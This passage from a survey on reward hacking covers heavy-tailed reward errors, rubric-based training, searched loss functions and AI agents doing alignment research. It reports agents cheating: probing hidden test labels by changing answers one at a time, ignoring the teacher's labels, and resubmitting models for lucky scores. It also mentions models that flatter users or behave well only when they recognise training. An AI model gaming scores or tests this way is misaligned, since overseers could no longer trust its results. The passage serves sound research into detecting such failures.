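They found the same contrast when a program accepts any answer that scores above a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, raising the threshold eventually selects answers that are no better than average. The result depends on how the two tails compare, because in the basketball-style calculation above, the two halves would stay equal for any distribution that value and error share, even a heavy-tailed one (as long as it has an average). In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is merely useless, from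 a strong form, in which it does harm. They too show that the tail of the error decides which form occurs.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of this danger in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random sequences with each model, and used one of them to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails. A targeted search for overrated text also found little to exploit. If a policy produced the best sequence from that search 1% of the time, its KL divergence would be about 13, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03.

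This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because the tests measured scores rather than errors. The favourable results also assume that errors are independent of an answer's true quality, which is probably false in practice. The unfavourable theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues note that a reward with an upper limit would rule out this kind of failure.

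Best-of-$n$ sampling offers some protection because it can't make any answer more than $n$ times as likely. With 1,000 tries, the one-in-$10^{12}$ answer remains rarer than one in a billion. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the score can therefore grow only slowly with $n$. But the threshold result implies that with enough tries the chosen answers would be no better than average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes tuning the strength of selection to stop near the peak, and reports clearly better results than plain best-of-$n$.

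### Written criteria as rewards

A rubric splits the score into named criteria, such as "mentions the maximum safe dose" for a medical question. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and third earns 0.7. People can read every criterion and weight, but the model that applies them is still opaque.

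Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models on medical and scientific rubrics. They measured two ways this training can go wrong. The judge may accept answers that don't meet a criterion, or the rubric may omit something important.

To detect the first problem, three stronger models rechecked every criterion that the training judge had newly accepted. When the judge was GPT-4o-mini, the share that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% without rising. The most common mistake, a third of all cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a criterion with several parts.

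Using a better judge didn't solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the better judge against the model it started from. Judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the same judges preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. The next table shows how their ratings changed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

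| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

Because the rubrics were readable, Mahmoud and colleagues could look for the reason. They sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, while 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The trained model's answers were longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The imbalance in the weights is a plausible explanation, but the researchers did not test it by changing them. They also used language models rather than people as evaluators.

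The experiment doesn't show whether rubrics resist exploitation better than an ordinary reward model, because the researchers did not train a policy on one for comparison. The clearest evidence for readable rubrics is that they helped with diagnosis, since a single score would not have shown that almost all the weight rewarded additions, or which half of a criterion the judge had overlooked.

Because a readable rubric can be put into a prompt, unlike an ordinary reward model's millions of weights, Mahmoud and colleagues could also use it to build a new warning signal. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the same answers were without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to do what the rubric asks unprompted. With the weaker judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the point where the stronger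 models' scores peaked, while the training reward was still rising.

Other researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so that the policy doesn't keep optimising the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave judges known biases, so they could identify when a policy began exploiting a bias and compare how easily policies discovered different ones.

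Another approach looks for signs of exploitation inside the policy, the language model being trained. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) compared the policy's internal activity on normal answers and on answers that exploited the reward model, and found clear differences. The method passes this information to the reward model during training. But in the published example, the policy kept repeating one pattern, so the differences may partly reflect repetitive text, and a subtler exploit might be harder to detect.

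## Does it matter that people cannot interpret the objective?

An objective that nobody understands could contain a flaw that does harm only once a capable AI system exploits it. But engineers already use losses that they only partly understand, and even a simple loss can produce a model that nobody can interpret. How much a flaw matters depends largely on how people use the objective. If they use it only to train a model and measure success separately, a flaw usually shows up as a poor result. If they also use it to measure success, the flaw can give a bad result a good score.

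### The argument for concern

The argument combines points that several researchers have made:

1. The objective is one of the few parts of training that people can inspect.
2. The only evidence that a searched objective is sound comes from the tests in the search.
3. Stronger optimisers reach conditions that those tests did not cover.
4. Flaws in the objective will therefore appear late and without warning.

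Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, explains in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that the objective deserves inspection because the reward function has a huge influence on what a program learns to do, despite being a tiny part of its code. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, can learn from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If someone swaps the two signs, the same program becomes just as skilled at losing. Anyone who reads the code can see that swap, but nobody could spot a comparable change among the 754,778 numbers of DiscoRL's learning rule.

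A person who writes a reward usually has a reason for each term, so other people can check the reasons as well as the results. A search provides only results, and only for the conditions it tested. DiscoPOP, for example, failed at values of $\beta$ that its search did not include.

The results can also mislead. Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying sounds sensible but is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, because a program can punish only the lies it detects. Similarly, the fitness measure in a search can penalize only the cheating it detects. If one objective trains a model to cheat undetected and another trains an honest but weaker model, the search will keep the first.

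*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) describes two ways that people might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can learn and do roughly what people can. In the first, an automated search finds both the learning algorithm and the part that calculates rewards, tangled together in a black box. In the second, people design the learning algorithm and write the reward function themselves. Byrnes thought the first approach much less likely, partly because people had invented every successful learning algorithm so far.

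DiscoRL has made that reason outdated. But DiscoRL matches only half of the black box, because its learning rule is opaque while its reward is the game score. Byrnes also wrote that he had no idea which of the two routes would make safe AGI easier to build, so his essay doesn't argue that a searched objective is more dangerous.

The strongest recent case for concern is *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper is about the plan to have AI agents do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, because a mistake might not show up until someone has deployed a dangerous system.

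They are especially concerned about agents that define metrics as well as optimise them, because all later research that optimises a flawed metric would inherit the flaw, and reviewers might not notice it. Training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that people miss. Agents also make mistakes that people rarely make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" when the model under test can read the name.

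Some of the premises are better supported than others. More optimisation exposed flaws in reward models, but in the experiments by Gao and colleagues a larger policy did not reach them sooner. The conclusion also needs two more conditions. Flaws will appear without warning only if nobody has an independent measure of what people want, and too late only if the first failure does serious harm. Researchers noticed the damage to Netflix's VMAF score and to translation metrics because they had other ways to judge the results, such as PSNR or human raters. Both conditions could hold for very capable AI systems, but neither holds for an image classifier.

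### Helping a model learn or defining its goal

Baikal is used to train a network to recognise digits, and people then measure the network's accuracy, so they would notice a drop in accuracy if Baikal worked badly. When Yan and colleagues trained a translation model on BLEURT, BLEURT also defined success, so a paragraph praising a hotel counted as an excellent translation of almost anything. The problem became visible only when the translations were scored with a different metric.

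Engineers often deliberately use one measure to define the goal and another to help the system learn. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes tasks whose true measure is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. This measure is hard to learn from, so experts write a second reward that gives more frequent feedback. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises a similar division in Byrnes's account of the brain, where one system learns from experience and another, mostly hardwired, sets the goals and reward signals.

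An objective meant only to help learning can still change the agent's goal. Mirror Learning's theory rules this out for penalties like LPO's, at least under ideal conditions. DQNReg has no such guarantee, and in tasks with very small rewards, an agent trained on it would do best by stopping early.

A learning aid can also affect what a model pursues in a less obvious way. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave an example in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Suppose a developer trains a model on small mazes that all have a green arrow at the exit. The model might learn to head for the exit or to head for the arrow, and either habit would get a perfect score. The two habits would lead to different behavior only in a new maze with the arrow somewhere else.

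When two such models get the same training score, other details of the training process, including the learning rule, determine which one emerges. A searched rule could therefore favour arrow-seekers without scoring any lower in the search, even though people had defined the reward. None of the experiments on searched losses described earlier tested for this, so the risk is theoretical.

### A readable loss can still produce an opaque model

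Cross-entropy is a one-line formula, but the language models trained with it are among the least understood programs people have built. In *Response to Blake Richards*, Byrnes points out that developers have no scientific theory for determining which loss will produce an AI that tries to do what they want. If people learn so little about a model from reading its objective, being unable to interpret the objective may not matter much.

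This reply is strong for objectives that only help a network learn. Someone who can follow every step of the Baikal loss function still knows very little about how the trained network recognises a 7. Developers would learn more by testing the network or studying its internal workings.

The reply is weaker when the objective defines the goal, because someone who can read the objective can notice that it omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues could see that their medical rubrics rarely penalised errors. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applies eight simple checks to reward functions from research on self-driving cars and reports flaws in nearly all of them.

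That survey also shows that a readable objective, though it can be checked systematically, achieves little unless someone does the check. Leading journals and conferences had accepted the research, and their reviewers could have examined the rewards.

### Agents don't necessarily pursue their reward

Alex Turner's more basic objection is that a loss or reward only shapes a model during training, so nobody should assume that an agent will want its reward. In a typical method, a high reward makes the action that earned it more likely, along with the internal processes that produced it. The agent doesn't need any concept of reward for this to happen. If it never finds by chance a way to exploit a flaw in the reward function, it never learns to do so, and the flaw may have no effect.

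In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes discusses how many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted, even though the drugs would strongly activate the brain's reward system. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that blocks the reward. Byrnes adds that this is less comforting for a programmer, since an AI that edits its own reward function would be very hard to predict.

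Turner's point means that a bad reward doesn't automatically create an agent with bad aims. But a model can exploit a score without having any aims. Many small updates, each of which raised the score, led the translation model to its hotel review. Best-of-$n$ sampling also exploits errors in the score, whatever the language model's aims.

The distinction between learning aids and goals still matters to the people in charge even if, as Turner argues, no objective directly defines what an agent wants. They use scores to decide which model to release, and a flawed score misleads them whatever the model's goals are. Turner also asks developers to explain what kind of thinking a loss will produce, which makes an opaque objective harder to defend.

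### People used familiar losses before they understood them

People also find objectives by trial and error, so objectives found by automated search are not so unusual. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes developers who repeatedly adjust a reward until the system behaves as they want. Even cross-entropy still surprises researchers. Chen, Raventós and colleagues found that training a model with it for longer worsened the results when the model was given many tries.

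Thousands of researchers have trained models on cross-entropy for many purposes, which amounts to a large, unplanned held-out test. A new loss found by search may have been tested on only two datasets. Researchers could come to trust it as much over time, so this difference supports adopting it gradually.

For learning aids, gradual adoption should work well, because failures usually do little harm and are easy to see. Long use is less reassuring when the objective defines the goal. Netflix published VMAF in 2016, but researchers didn't report how easily contrast changes could raise the score until 2019. That delay did little harm in video compression, but a similar one could be much more serious if the score measured whether an AI system was safe to release.

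### What people still decide

In a 2025 *Nature* commentary on DiscoRL, the machine-learning researcher Joel Lehman wrote that AI will probably do more and more of the work of designing AI algorithms, but he doesn't think DiscoRL is close to removing human guidance. People designed its search space, which he considers the main advance. The space is broad enough to contain new ideas and smooth enough to search, but it effectively excludes radically different kinds of reinforcement learning, and someone would need a new insight to add them.

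Lehman also doubts that DiscoRL's method can keep producing new ideas, because it improves a rule through a long series of small steps. He notes that experts seem to favour language models, which can write code and explore more like a research community does.

The human-designed search space gives only limited reassurance, because it determines what information the rule receives and what kind of targets it produces, but not how the network computes the targets from that information.

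Lehman also argues that designing good rewards for complex real-world tasks remains unsolved, and that searches like DiscoRL's don't address it. His example is a language model that flatters users because flattery earns good feedback. A better learning rule would not fix this, and might make a model learn to flatter sooner. The largest problem is therefore with the objectives that define the goal, which people still mostly choose.

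### AI agents as alignment researchers

Language-model agents can now invent whole training methods, including the objectives. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents a problem that stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A weak model labels the training data, and the agents look for the best way to train a stronger model on those imperfect labels. The score is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

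$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained model} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher gets 60% right, the trained model 75%, and a model with correct labels 80%, the score is 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. According to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work by the AI company Anthropic, the best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the agents had worked on. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, it brought no clear improvement.

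One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, shows that people can read such an objective and still have reason to distrust it. The model has to say which of two chat answers is better. Part of its training rewards it for being confident and for keeping the same preference when the answers swap places. If $p$ is the probability it gives to the first answer, and $p'$ the probability it gives to whichever answer comes first after the swap, the reward is the average of

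$$\big(1 - |p - (1 - p')|\big)\,|2p - 1|$$

The reward does not depend on which answer is better. Whichever order the two answers appear in, a model that prefers the better one with 90% confidence gets 0.8, and so does a model that prefers the worse one with 90% confidence. A model that always chose the longer answer with complete confidence would get a perfect 1. The method therefore relies on earlier training with the teacher's labels to make the model prefer better answers. Anyone who optimised this reward much harder would have reason to check that the model still preferred them.

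Wen and colleagues describe some of the agents' ideas as "alien", but they could still understand them, in far less time than it would have taken to invent them. They expect such ideas to become harder to understand if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest training agents to make their work easy to follow. Anthropic warns of an "alien science" that people can't check.

The agents also cheated in ways nobody had predicted. On mathematics problems, one ignored the teacher and used the most common answer, which was usually correct. Others worked out the hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and seeing how the score changed.

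Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small language models. Each agent could try many training methods, which took about 30 minutes each. The score was the geometric mean of progress on several benchmarks. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on one and 20% on the other scored 40%. A method that made no progress on one of the benchmarks scored zero.

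The researchers also collected ideas from 28 experienced people for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents. People had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities.

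These methods were readable. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper that described the objective, the data and the reasons for the method. The agent couldn't change the paper after seeing the result, and a second model rejected it if the code did something different. Most methods used familiar techniques. For instance, 95% of those for reducing power-seeking trained on preferences, mostly with DPO. But writing down a reason doesn't test whether it is correct, and GPT-4 wrote some mistaken comments on its own losses.

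A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try for a better score by chance. The agents and the monitor both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so they may share blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues warn about this kind of shared error.

In both projects, people chose the tests that defined success, and the agents found ways to raise the scores. The training methods they found helped models learn, but the tests set the goal. Those tests are also proxies for what people want. Chen and colleagues point out that some dangerous behaviours have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet. If agents start to write the benchmarks as well, people will lose the independent check that makes it tolerable to use a method they can't interpret.

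### Can anyone judge a method without running it?

If experts could tell from a description which methods were sound, they would depend less on test scores. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill in language models. Experienced AI safety researchers rated research proposals written by a language model, and the study checked whether other models preferred the same ones. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the human preference in 60% of 92 pairs, whereas another person would agree in an estimated 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

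People also found it hard, with an estimated agreement of only 53% before they discussed the proposals, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The 77% applies only to clearer cases, in which the researchers felt confident and the two scores differed by at least 2 points out of 5. One reader of *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

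The result is also uncertain because, with only 92 pairs, a model's score can easily be off by 10 points. *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research would succeed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead compares models' proposals with research that people later published. In a blind review, experts rated the models' proposals below the published papers, with the largest gap in expected success.

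Neither benchmark involves judging a finished objective, which may be easier because the formula or code is available. But they give little reason to think that the opinion of human or AI experts can replace testing.

### What safeguards can detect

| Safeguard | What it can catch or prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted search space | Flaws that people can rule out in advance | Flaws that fit the restrictions |
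| Held-out tests | Objectives that work only on the search tasks | Rare failures, and tricks that also work on the new tasks |
| Adversarial search | Exploits that the search can reach | Exploits that need a stronger optimiser or that the judge can't recognise |
| Distillation into a formula | Faults that a reader can see in the formula | Cases where the formula and the network differ |
| Limits on optimisation | Some of the damage from a flaw | The flaw itself |

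Of these, only a restricted search space can rule out a flaw completely. Lu and colleagues restricted theirs so that every candidate met Mirror Learning's conditions, though that didn't guarantee a good rule. Restrictions written in ordinary language are less reliable, as Sygkounas and colleagues found when a language model reinvented methods that its prompt had banned.

Held-out tests exposed many of the failures in searched image losses, but such tests work less well when the new tasks share a weakness with the old ones. Wen and colleagues found that some tricks the agents had learned from mathematics and coding data also worked on test data chosen to be different, so they recommend entirely new datasets. It also helps to reserve a test that isn't used for any decisions along the way. Chen and colleagues used a held-out benchmark to choose between leading methods, then used a separate set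 of simulated conversations for the final check.

Rare failures are harder to catch by testing. If an objective badly misjudges one situation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random situations has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Heavy optimisation could still find it, as with translation metrics.

Researchers can look for such mistakes deliberately through adversarial search, which means optimising the objective as hard as possible and examining the results. This is how researchers found the checkerboard patterns that VMAF NEG scores highly. The method requires a reliable way to recognise a bad result, and even if it finds no mistakes, a stronger optimiser might. According to Hubinger, training a capable model on difficult cases could remove simple mistakes but leave a model that behaves well only because it recognises that it is in training.

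Symbolic distillation approximates a network with a formula that people can read, and one such formula was found to ignore the direction of the gradient. However, a fault in the formula may not exist in the network. The formula can also fail to show faults that the network does have, because the distillation program compares the two only on the inputs it tries. So far, the method has worked mainly for rules with very few inputs.

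Limiting optimisation can help even when nobody knows what is wrong with the objective. The simplest way is to stop training early. Byrnes thinks this is too crude for the kind of AGI he expects, because an agent that stops learning too soon may misunderstand the goal in other ways. It is also difficult to choose when to stop without an independent measure of the goal. A KL penalty has a similar weakness, and it may offer little protection if a reward model's errors can be enormous.

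*Active Inverse Reward Design* builds on another approach, in which the AI system treats its reward function as imperfect evidence of what people want, so it can be cautious where the reward may not be reliable. This makes sense for a reward that a person wrote, because the choice of terms reveals something about the person's intentions. A reward found by search reveals mainly what raised the fitness measure, so the system would do better to infer people's intentions from the fitness measure they chose.
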